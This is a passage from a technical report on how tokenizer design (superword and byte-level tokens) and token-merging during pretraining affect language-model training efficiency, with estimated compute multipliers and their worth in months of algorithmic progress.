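Tao and colleagues had earlier recommended larger vocabularies for larger models, which implies longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that this earlier study changed token length only through vocabulary size. A large output layer uses too large a share of a small model's resources, so the best vocabulary size grows with the model for that reason alone. The study also tested only token lengths that ordinary BPE can reach, and its evaluation gave tokenizers with longer tokens more bytes of context. Schaeffer and Koyejo add that the vocabulary size Tao and colleagues tested on tasks came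 from a units error in their fitting code.

### Other languages

The best number of bytes per token depends on how much information a byte carries. Russian and Hindi need two or three bytes for most letters. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained BLT models on six languages with 10²⁰ FLOPs each and compared the results with the number of bytes each language needs for the same sentences. As a control, they inserted meaningless bytes into English text to double its length.

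| Language | Length in bytes, relative to English | Best bytes per token | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per token in a joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 3.71 | 62 | 3.38 |
| French | 1.2 | 4.16 | 58 | 3.65 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 5.11 | 61 | 4.12 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 4.58 | 76 | 3.84 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 5.67 | 96 | 5.03 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 8.09 | 96 | 6.32 |
| English, doubled | 2.0 | 6.97 | 91 | not tested |

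Doubling the length of English text without adding information almost doubled the best token length. The best token therefore seems closer to holding a fixed amount of content than a fixed number of bytes. When one model learned all six languages, the best amount of data was about 70 to 80 bytes per parameter in each language, and the best tokens were somewhat shorter.

Current multilingual tokenizers produce tokens that are longer than the optimum in English and Arabic but much shorter than the optimum in Vietnamese and Hindi. Superwords could help in languages where tokens are too short. Arnett and colleagues trained up to 2,940 SuperBPE tokenizers for single languages and chose the best vocabulary size for each language. In a random sample of ten languages, they could make the token counts for the same content almost equal across languages, which no choice of vocabulary sizes achieved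 with ordinary BPE. They did not train language models with these tokenizers.

Using the same number of tokens for the same content in every language would make Russian and Arabic tokens longer than is best. If English tokens averaged 3.71 bytes, equal counts would require about 7.4 bytes per token in Russian and 5.9 in Arabic, but the best values are 5.67 and 4.58.

### Independent tests of superwords

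The clearest test by a model developer comes from Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, that trained on 17 trillion tokens. While choosing its tokenizer, the developers built a version of SuperBPE that needed about 29% fewer tokens than BPE for English and 27% fewer for reasoning traces, the long texts in which a model works through a problem. But in their experiments they could not reproduce the higher task scores reported for SuperBPE, and they kept BPE with 200,000 entries.

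Sirovatka and colleagues do not give the scores, the size of the test models or what they held equal, so their result is weaker evidence than a full comparison would be. If the scores were really equal, SuperBPE still had an advantage, because 29% fewer tokens would have made the finished model considerably cheaper to use in English. The developers evidently wanted better scores before adopting an unusual tokenizer.

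Meister's test is better controlled, because every vocabulary had about 128,000 entries and every model trained on the same documents. As described earlier, the model with a SuperBPE tokenizer had fewer bits per byte than the one with a similar BPE tokenizer at 596 million parameters, but more at 1.27 billion. This matches the decline that Limisiewicz and colleagues found, and here vocabulary size cannot explain it. The SuperBPE model may have used less compute, since it splits the same text into fewer tokens. But the token counts differed by at most 14%, while the 1% loss gap at the larger size corresponds to about 20% of the compute at Qiu and colleagues' exponent.

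In the same models, compression predicted quality poorly. Its rank correlation was −0.32 with bits per byte on text like the training data, −0.14 with the BLiMP grammar test and +0.26 with the MBPP programming test, none statistically significant. MBPP scores correlated more strongly, at 0.61, with how well token boundaries matched the boundaries of a programming language's units. Meister attributes this mainly to how tokenizers handle line breaks. This result and the one for boundary markers in the byte experiments suggest that where a tokenizer splits text can matter as much as how often.

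There are also favourable results, but on small models. *SupraTok* (2025), which introduces another tokenizer that crosses word boundaries, reports gains with the 12- and 24-layer designs of GPT-2. At each size, the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with longer tokens read more text for about the same compute. Both sizes had vocabularies of 256,000 entries, and in the smaller one, scoring all the entries takes more than twice as much compute as the trunk. Longer tokens save an unusually large amount of compute in such a model, so its gains are weak evidence about large models.

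*Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026) tests the AdaBPE tokenizer on ordinary text and on documents in LaTeX, a format for typesetting mathematics. AdaBPE compresses the LaTeX documents better than SuperBPE or BPE does. But the language models in the study used only AdaBPE and SuperBPE, so their results don't show whether superwords improve on BPE.

### Tokenizers in released models

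Virtually all current large language models use BPE, according to Schmidt and colleagues. Their vocabularies have grown over the years, from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. The length of English tokens varies much less because ordinary BPE cannot cross word boundaries. On one collection of English web pages, Sirovatka and colleagues measured these averages:

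| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 200,000 | 4.84 |
| GPT-OSS | 200,000 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 4.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 128,000 | 4.70 |
| Qwen 3 | 152,000 | 4.64 |

All five are about one byte above the best token length that Limisiewicz and colleagues found for English at their largest budgets. The developers of the five may still have good reasons for such large vocabularies. In the tests for Trinity, increasing the vocabulary from 131,000 to 200,000 entries lowered the loss of small models and made tokens noticeably longer in French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

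Anthropic moved towards shorter tokens in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, whose new tokenizer turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of text. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, believes this was the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer. The price per token stayed the same, so processing the same text can cost up to 35% more. Anthropic says the model nevertheless used fewer tokens in total on an internal programming test.

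The increase may be near the top of that range in practice. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports 32 to 34% more tokens for prompts of over 10,000 tokens, and 42 to 45% more for shorter ones. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, compared Anthropic's token counts with its own tokenizer's counts on real traffic, so the old and new figures come from different texts.

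Anthropic's only explanation is that the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text". Using a third more tokens for the same text would lower a tokenizer's average from 4.6 bytes per token to about 3.5, close to the optimum in the scaling experiments. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the average for either tokenizer, and Anthropic may have had a different purpose, such as splitting numbers or code more consistently. The change shows that a leading developer will accept longer sequences, and higher costs for its customers, for some other benefit.

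### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues and Limisiewicz and colleagues disagree even about small models. Liu and colleagues found a lower loss with SuperBPE than with BPE at 680 million parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter (about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs). Limisiewicz and colleagues found a higher loss with SuperBPE at almost the same budget. The baselines probably explain much of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues gave both tokenizers 200,000 entries, most of which do little for ordinary BPE but add a lot of compute in a small model. Increasing the vocabulary from 128,000 to 200,000 entries adds about a fifth to the compute per token for a model with a trunk of 340 million parameters. A BPE model with a smaller vocabulary would have been a stronger baseline.

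At 8 billion parameters, the same change adds only about 4%, so it cannot explain why Liu and colleagues found such a small penalty at that size. Their SuperBPE model's loss was 0.2% higher than their BPE model's. In the largest runs of Limisiewicz and colleagues, which used about a ninth of the compute, the gap was already 1.2%. The two teams used different training data and learning rates, and Liu and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, any of which could explain the difference.

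The task scores may be easier to reconcile. SuperBPE's original gain came mostly from multiple-choice tests, and may have come from the model learning the format earlier. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite three studies in which the ability to answer with an option's letter appears abruptly during pre-training. If so, smaller models would show no gain because they have not learned the format with either tokenizer. Meister, for example, left out a reading test with four options because the models were only guessing. Arcee's developers may have found no gain for the same reason. With longer training, the BPE model should also learn the format, and most of SuperBPE's lead on these tests would disappear.

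## Merging neighbouring tokens for part of training

Permanently longer tokens reduce the compute needed to run a model, but in the scaling experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues they also raised the loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer can instead use longer units only at the start of training and then return to ordinary tokens. Shao, Meng and Zhou (2024) introduced this method as patch-level training in *Beyond Next Token Prediction*. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) got the idea from their byte-level simulation, described earlier, and presented nearly the same method as token-superposition training in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*. They learned of the earlier paper only after finishing their work.

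### How merging works

In the first phase of training, the program cuts the text into bags of s neighbouring tokens and averages the embeddings in each bag. The trunk then processes one position per bag instead of one per token. At each position, the model predicts the next bag using its ordinary output layer, which produces a single set of probabilities for all s tokens. The loss is the average of their usual losses:

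loss = −(1/s) × [ln P(y₁) + ln P(y₂) + … + ln P(yₛ)]

With s = 4 and one token per word, "So long and thanks for all the fish" makes two bags. The model receives the average of the embeddings for "So", "long", "and" and "thanks", and its target is the bag containing "for", "all", "the" and "fish". If it gives these tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.01, their losses are 2.30, 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61 nats, and the loss for the bag is their average, 2.88 nats.

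The loss is lowest, at ln 4 or 1.39, when each of the four tokens has a probability of 0.25. It cannot reach zero because the four probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The gradient for each correct token's score is its probability minus 0.25, which here gives −0.15, −0.20, −0.05 and −0.24. A training step therefore raises all four scores, and it raises the score for "fish" the most.

A model trained only on bags cannot write text, because it predicts the next few tokens together, without their order. In the second phase, training returns to single tokens and next-token prediction. Nous Research, where Peng and colleagues work, reports that the loss jumps by one to two nats at the switch and recovers within a few thousand steps. Merging adds no parameters and does not change the tokenizer, trunk or output layer, so the finished model needs no more compute to run.

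### Two ways to use the saving

A bag takes as much compute as a single token, so the first phase needs only 1/s of the usual compute for the same text. Shao and colleagues keep the text fixed and save compute. If training merges a share λ of the text, the total compute is

λ/s + 1 − λ

times that of ordinary training. They mostly use bags of four for two-thirds of the text, which halves the compute. In practice, the merged phase ran 3.5 times as fast as ordinary training instead of four times, because loading data and combining gradients from several processors also take time. Total training time fell to 52%.

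Peng and colleagues keep the compute fixed and read more text. A merged step covers s times as much text as an ordinary step for the same number of FLOPs. If a share r of the steps are merged, the model reads

rs + 1 − r

times as much text. With bags of six in 30% of the steps, that is 2.5 times as much.

Both formulas can describe the same run. Shao and colleagues' usual settings amount to merging tokens in a third of the steps, which lets a model read twice as much text as ordinary training with the same compute. The procedures differ slightly at the switch, where Shao and colleagues restart the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, while Peng and colleagues continue from the saved checkpoint.

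### Half the compute on the same text

Shao and colleagues trained models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on up to 360 billion tokens. Each row of the table compares two models trained on the same text. The one trained with merging used half the compute. The rows are ordered by tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss, ordinary | Loss, merged | Difference |
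|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 45 billion | 122 | 2.526 | 2.553 | +0.027 |
| 2.7 billion | 360 billion | 133 | 1.961 | 1.980 | +0.019 |
| 370 million | 90 billion | 243 | 2.460 | 2.468 | +0.008 |
| 1.3 billion | 360 billion | 277 | 2.102 | 2.108 | +0.006 |
| 780 million | 360 billion | 462 | 2.217 | 2.208 | −0.009 |
| 370 million | 180 billion | 486 | 2.423 | 2.413 | −0.010 |
| 370 million | 360 billion | 973 | 2.392 | 2.368 | −0.024 |

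Shao and colleagues report that merging does worse as models grow and better as the amount of text grows. They suggest that model size matters because a larger model has more parameters to adapt after the switch. Tokens per parameter may describe both trends more simply, since the difference in the table falls steadily as that ratio rises, whatever the model size. Merging matches ordinary training on the same text at roughly 350 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal 20. Below 350, it saves half the compute but ends with a higher loss.

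In the 370-million-parameter runs, merged training on 90 billion tokens takes as much compute as ordinary training on 45 billion, and reaches a loss of 2.468 compared with 2.526. By interpolation, ordinary training would need about 83 billion tokens to reach 2.468, so the compute multiplier is 1.8. With twice the compute, the multiplier rises to about 2.5, because a small model's loss curve flattens as it trains on more text.

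These multipliers may be too high because the baseline was probably undertuned. Shao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every model. Peng and colleagues tested a range of learning rates on models with 270 and 600 million parameters and found that 0.001 to 0.002 worked best. Wen and colleagues had found a similar weakness in baselines that copied GPT-3's learning rate.

Task scores changed little. The average over six tests was 0.3 to 0.8 points higher with merging at each of the four model sizes, based on one run per method. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, two of the models trained with merging scored higher than their baselines and two scored lower.

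The method also worked with repeated text. When Shao and colleagues trained the smallest model on six passes over 60 billion tokens, merging lowered perplexity from 11.0 to 10.5 with half the compute. A single pass over 360 billion different tokens, also with merging, had given 10.7. The extra text that merging uses therefore need not all be new, at least for a small model.

### The same loss in fewer hours

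Peng and colleagues ran larger tests on two models. One has 3 billion parameters and used bags of six. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, and used bags of 16. The researchers measured time in GPU-hours, the hours of work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's B200.

| Model | Steps | Merged steps | Text read, in tokens | GPU-hours | Final loss |
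|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 20,000 | 0 | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
| 3B, ordinary | 36,000 | 0 | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| 3B, ordinary | 50,000 | 0 | 105 billion | 622 | 2.640 |
| 3B, merged | 20,000 | 6,000 | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| 10B, ordinary | 125,000 | 0 | 1.05 trillion | 12,311 | 2.252 |
| 10B, merged | 49,983 | 12,483 | 2 trillion | 4,768 | 2.236 |

At 3 billion parameters, merging reaches the same loss as the 36,000-step baseline in 56% of the time, a multiplier of 1.8. At 10 billion parameters, it reaches a slightly lower loss than the baseline in 39% of the time, a multiplier of at least 2.5 in FLOPs and 2.6 in GPU-hours.

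The task scores are consistent with the losses. The merged 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on HellaSwag and 32.8% on MMLU, against 62.3% and 32.7% for the 36,000-step baseline. The merged 10-billion-parameter model beat its baseline on seven of eight tests, including MMLU, where it scored 39.0% against 37.4%. The full results in the paper show a small fall on OpenbookQA, from 44.0% to 43.2%, although Nous Research says every benchmark improved.

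With equal compute, merging lowered the loss by 0.132 at 3 billion parameters, almost twice the 0.070 and 0.076 that Peng and colleagues found at 270 and 600 million. This may not mean that larger models benefit more, because the 20,000-step baseline looks unusually poor. The baseline's loss falls by 0.131 from 42 to 75 billion tokens, but by only 0.037 from 75 to 105 billion. The first drop is about three and a half times the second, whereas on a curve of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it would be about twice.

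The learning rate is a possible cause. Peng and colleagues thought tuning it would take too much compute at the two larger sizes, so they used recommended values. For the 3-billion-parameter model this was 0.0002, a fifth of the best value at 600 million parameters. A learning rate that is too low does the most harm in a short run. A low rate may have harmed the merged run too, so tuning both runs could raise or lower the multiplier of 1.8.

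The results for small models are more reliable because their learning rates were tuned. At 270 million parameters, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.212 after 20,000 steps and 3.092 after 100,000, while merging reached 3.142 after 20,000. Ordinary training would therefore need roughly 2.3 to 2.6 times as many steps to match merging, depending on the shape of the loss curve between the two baseline runs. Peng and colleagues did not repeat any run with another seed, but the improvement of 0.07 is more than ten times the variation between seeds that Meister measured, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

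### What the speedup costs in text

When both models read the same amount of text, however, ordinary training produced the better model. After 105 billion tokens, the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the merged model (2.640 versus 2.676), but it took 622 GPU-hours instead of 247. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for a developer who has only 105 billion tokens and wants the best possible model of this size.

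Merging needed 40% more text than ordinary training to reach a loss of about 2.68, but took 44% less time. For the 10-billion-parameter model, it needed 90% more text and took 61% less time. Peng and colleagues did not train an ordinary version of the larger model on 2 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 23,500 GPU-hours. That version's loss would certainly have been below 2.252 and might have been below the merged model's 2.236.

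Part of the saving therefore comes from using more text in place of some compute. This requires additional text that is about as good as the rest. If a developer has to add worse text to fill the merged phase, the speedup will be smaller than in these experiments, where all the text came from the same large collections.

At 270 million parameters, merging seems to require hardly any extra text. The merged run used 105 billion tokens, about 390 per parameter, and ordinary training would have needed roughly 100 to 110 billion to reach the same loss. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods tied at close to the same number of tokens per parameter.

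### Cheaper settings

Peng and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of bag size and merging time. All the runs below lasted 20,000 steps and used the same compute.

| Tokens per bag | Share of steps merged | Text read, in tokens | Loss, 270 million parameters | Loss, 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0% | 42 billion | 3.212 | 3.019 |
| 2 | 30% | 55 billion | 3.172 | 2.976 |
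| 4 | 10% | 55 billion | 3.155 | 2.960 |
| 6 | 10% | 63 billion | 3.150 | 2.952 |
| 4 | 30% | 80 billion | 3.146 | 2.949 |
| 6 | 30% | 105 billion | 3.142 | 2.944 |
| 12 | 30% | 180 billion | 3.145 | 2.949 |
| 6 | 70% | 189 billion | 3.166 | 2.973 |

They recommend bags of four to eight tokens in 20 to 40% of the steps. Within that range, the loss hardly changes, but the amount of text needed varies a lot. Bags of six in only 10% of the steps give about 89% of the improvement that bags of six in 30% of the steps give, with a third of the additional text. Using larger bags for a short time works better than using smaller bags for a long time. With 55 billion tokens, bags of four clearly beat bags of two at both model sizes.

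Light merging can reach a lower loss than ordinary training even on the same amount of text. Ordinary training of the 270-million-parameter model on 63 billion tokens would take 50% more compute than the merged run and, judging from the two baseline runs, would reach a loss of about 3.18, compared with 3.150 for the merged run. Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern with 370 million parameters and 90 billion tokens. On a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest when they merged about a quarter of it. On a fixed compute budget with unlimited text, merging about two-thirds was best.

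Both experiments used small models trained on at least 150 tokens per parameter. Nobody has yet shown that light merging beats ordinary training on the same amount of text in a larger model or near the compute-optimal point.

Bags of 16 may have been a wasteful choice for the 10-billion-parameter model. Nous Research has only thin evidence for its claim that the best bag size grows with the model. The lowest loss came with bags of seven at 270 million parameters and bags of eight at 600 million, and the neighbouring sizes were about equally good. When tokens were merged in 30% of the steps at 270 million parameters, going from bags of six to bags of 16 more than doubled the text used and slightly raised the loss. Shao and colleagues found that, for the same compute, bags of eight were no better than bags of four, although the larger bags used twice as much text in the merged phase. If larger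 models behave similarly, the 10-billion-parameter run could have achieved nearly the same speedup with far less text.

The best bag size may also depend on the tokenizer. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, bags of two and four gave almost identical losses with the Llama 2 tokenizer, but bags of four were slightly worse than bags of two with the Llama 3 tokenizer, whose tokens are longer. This makes sense if the best bag size depends on the amount of text at each position, and it suggests that fewer superword tokens could be merged into each bag before the loss worsened.

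### Which parts of the method matter

Merging changes both what the model reads and what it predicts. Peng and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using bags of four tokens in half of the training steps. One version averaged the input embeddings but predicted only one token. Another read single tokens and predicted the next four as a bag. Each did better than ordinary training, and the full method, which makes both changes, did better than either.

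The version that changes only the target uses no additional text, so developers can get part of the benefit even when text is scarce. It resembles the multi-token loss in varunneal's speedrun entry. Peng and colleagues show its advantage only as a curve and have not compared it with multi-token prediction, so it is still unclear how much it would help a developer who is short of text.

Averaging discards the order of the tokens in a bag. Shao and colleagues tried to preserve it with an extra layer at the input and another at the output, both of which they removed at the switch. The two layers lowered perplexity in the first phase from 159 to 87, but raised the finished model's perplexity from 11.46 to 12.33. Adding only one of them made little difference to the finished model (11.63 with the input layer and 11.50 with the output layer). Nous Research also found no benefit from adding position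 information to the embeddings before averaging, or from giving each token in the bag its own output head.

Both teams conclude that the first phase must produce representations that ordinary training can use directly. To test this, Peng and colleagues repeated the merged 3-billion-parameter run but replaced the embedding table and the output matrix with random values at the switch to ordinary training. The loss was 2.938, compared with 2.676 without the replacement and 2.808 for ordinary training alone with the same compute.

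The result shows that the benefit depends on keeping these two matrices, but not that merging trains them especially well. Replacing them midway through ordinary training would also damage a model, and Peng and colleagues did not measure by how much. Their model had only 14,000 steps left to recover from the replacement.

Why averaging the input helps is an open question. A bag of four lets the model look back over four times as much text, but this is not the main reason, because perplexity rose by only 0.06 when Shao and colleagues shortened the context to cancel the advantage. The merged tokens do need to be neighbours for the full benefit. When Shao and colleagues averaged tokens from randomly chosen passages instead, the final model was much worse than with ordinary merging, though still better than one trained without a first phase. Peng and colleagues suggest that bags act as a simpler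 version of language, from which a model can learn topics and common word combinations before exact wording, but they have not tested this idea.

### An independent test

Wang, Luo and colleagues independently tested merging in *Byte Language Models* (October 2026). They trained models with and without merging at several compute budgets. The models with merging used bags of four tokens for the first 30% of training steps. They fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the results, so we can compare the best model of each kind at a given budget.

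At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the fitted loss of subword models is 1.070 bits per byte with ordinary training and 1.060 with merging, which corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.24. When both models have extra embeddings for pairs of tokens, the multiplier is about 1.33. For byte models, it is about 1.18 with extra embeddings for short byte sequences but only 0.89 without them, so merging alone slightly slows their training at this budget. The differences in loss are around 1%, and each multiplier depends on two fitted curves, so these figures are imprecise.

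The multipliers for subword models are still well below the 1.8 to 2.6 of the earlier experiments. Part of the difference probably comes from model size, which Wang and colleagues allow to vary. Under their formula, the best ordinary subword model at this budget has about 400 million parameters and 4 billion training tokens, or under 10 tokens per parameter. Such a model still improves quickly with more training, so the baseline can close a given gap in loss with little extra compute. Peng and colleagues trained their 270-million-parameter baseline on at least 155 tokens per parameter and their mixture-of-experts baseline on about 1,000 per active parameter, where the loss curve is much flatter.

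A developer who wants a small, cheap model and has plenty of text should therefore gain more from merging than one who trains at the compute-optimal point. The 3-billion-parameter model fits this explanation less well. Its multiplier was 1.8 even though the matching baseline was trained on only 25 tokens per parameter, but it also used larger bags than Wang and colleagues' models and an untuned learning rate. A direct test would be to train ordinary and merged models at several sizes and amounts of text, tuning the learning rate for each. Until someone does this at 10 billion parameters or more, the multiplier for the largest models will remain a guess.

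## What the gains mean for the scaling of training compute

Most of the experiments described so far used less than 10²³ FLOPs. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. A method's value at that scale depends on whether its compute multiplier changes as training compute grows.

### Constant and changing multipliers

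When developers split each budget well between model size and text, the loss roughly follows a curve of this form:

L = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and γ set the height and steepness of the rest. If a method makes each FLOP worth m ordinary ones at every budget, mC replaces C:

L = E + A·(mC)^(−γ) = E + (A·m^(−γ))·C^(−γ)

Such a method lowers A and leaves γ alone. If a method changes the exponent from γ to γ′, the multiplier depends on the budget:

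m(C) = k·C^(γ′/γ − 1)

where k is a constant. The three hypothetical methods below all start with a multiplier of 1.25 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Same exponent | Exponent 5% larger | Exponent 5% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10²² | 1.25 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.25 | 1.98 | 0.79 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.25 | 2.49 | 0.63 |

Small experiments can easily miss such a trend. A 5% larger exponent raises the multiplier by only 12% for each tenfold increase in compute. With one run per method and the seed-to-seed variation Meister measured, the change between two multipliers is uncertain by about 6%.

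### Two past gains that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on past gains. It compares transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard in language modelling before 2017, using models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

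The correction of the 2020 scaling rules also saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute a developer saves by following Hoffmann and colleagues' split between parameters and text instead of the earlier one. It gives a multiplier of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, suggests that nobody corrected the mistake until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large.

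Most smaller improvements seem to have roughly constant multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes that developers have made to transformers since 2017, including a new activation function and a new way to encode positions. The exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, which they treat as no real change. If the difference is real, though, it would raise the multiplier by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute.

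Their results, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, imply a total multiplier of 3,360 over LSTMs. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

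Past gains may also have grown with scale because of which methods researchers pursued. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers may have favoured algorithms suited to large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. If so, methods that work best at small scale may exist but have received little attention.

### Which way each method moves

Measured by loss, the multiplier for multi-token prediction is below 1 in small models and rises as models grow. In DeepSeek's much larger models, the penalty had disappeared. These results don't show that the saving keeps growing, because the multiplier may level off near 1.

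Developers normally use a larger compute budget to train a larger model on more text, and these two changes can have opposite effects on a method's gains. In Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, the programming gains from multi-token prediction increased with model size but shrank with longer training. Token superposition did better with more tokens per parameter. For either method, the trend with compute therefore depends on how the developer divides the budget between model size and text.

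Superword tokens seem to become less useful as compute budgets grow. In the scaling experiments, SuperBPE's multiplier fell as if its exponent were about 7% smaller than BPE's. Extrapolating this trend gives a multiplier of about 0.58 at 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, but Liu and colleagues' pair of 8-billion-parameter models, which used that budget, gave about 0.95. The extrapolation is therefore unreliable even slightly beyond the range of the data.

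Longer extrapolations are less reliable. The formula that Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted to their byte-based models implies, if taken literally, that at 10²⁵ FLOPs, 4.57-byte tokens would need seven or eight times as much compute as tokens of the best length to reach the same loss. At that scale, the predicted loss is only about 0.02 bits per byte above its floor, and the floor is uncertain by 0.015, so a small error in the floor would change the multiplier greatly.

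| Method | Estimated multiplier | Trend | Largest budget behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, by MBPP score | 1.3 to 1.7 | Rises with model size, falls with longer training | 4 × 10²² |
| Multi-token prediction, by loss | 0.6 with three modules, about 1 with one light module | Rises with model size | Under 10²³ |
| SuperBPE, by loss | 0.67 to 0.95 | Probably falls with budget | 1.7 × 10²² |
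| Token superposition, by loss | 1.2 to 2.6 | Rises with tokens per parameter; unknown at large budgets | 6 × 10²¹ |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is about 16,000 times as large as the biggest baseline in the superposition experiments. If the exponent changed by 1%, the multiplier would change by about 10% over that range. A 5% change would turn a multiplier of 2 into 3.2 or 1.2, depending on the direction of the change.

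### How many months a gain is worth

One way to put a multiplier in proportion is to compare it with the usual pace of progress. If algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, a multiplier m is worth

months = 12 × ln m / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Across three generations of Llama models, multiplying training compute by *e*, or about 2.7, raised capability by an average of 0.168 units. At fixed compute, frontier capability rose by 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year.

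The estimate is rough. Using one Llama generation at a time gives annual factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

Other studies give very different rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a factor of 3 per year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. It estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. That estimate includes improvements made after pre-training.

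| Annual efficiency gain | Multiplier of 1.2 | Multiplier of 1.8 | Multiplier of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.0 months | 6.4 months | 10.0 months |
| 6-fold | 1.2 months | 3.9 months | 6.1 months |
| 16-fold | 0.8 months | 2.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 60-fold | 0.5 months | 1.7 months | 2.7 months |

At the sixfold rate, the best result for token superposition, a multiplier of 2.5, equals about six months of progress, and a multiplier of 1.2 equals about five weeks. The threefold rate may be a fairer comparison for methods that change only pre-training, but even at that rate a multiplier of 2.5 equals less than a year of progress.

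These are one-time gains. A developer who adopts the method moves ahead by that many months but does not progress faster afterwards unless the multiplier keeps growing with the budget.

The measured gain also depends on the compute budget at which a company compares its algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the 2026 model, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead runs the new algorithms on the 2025 budget, the old algorithms would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The second figure is the better guide to progress without more compute. Davidson expects the two to be close in practice because companies probably compare algorithms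 every few months.

### Compute growth in 2026

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, a multiplier of 2.5 equals about seven months of growth. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has risen more slowly, by about 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate would take more than two years to match a 2.5-fold saving.

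Growth in training compute could slow in the next few years. Epoch AI argues that the leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips because they used only part of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on how many chips manufacturers can make. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, efficiency gains would matter more, since a 2.5-fold gain would equal a full year of growth.

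Some recent models used less compute than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. He writes that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in capability, though compute may still be the most important resource for research.

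The figure includes reinforcement learning after pre-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The statement therefore does not show that frontier budgets have stopped growing. But if outside estimates have overstated compute by a growing margin, efficiency has improved faster than studies based on those estimates suggest.

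These gains also affect regulation based on compute thresholds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A 2.5-fold gain would cut a training run from 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to 8 × 10²⁵, below the higher threshold but still far above the lower one.

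### Why multipliers do not simply multiply

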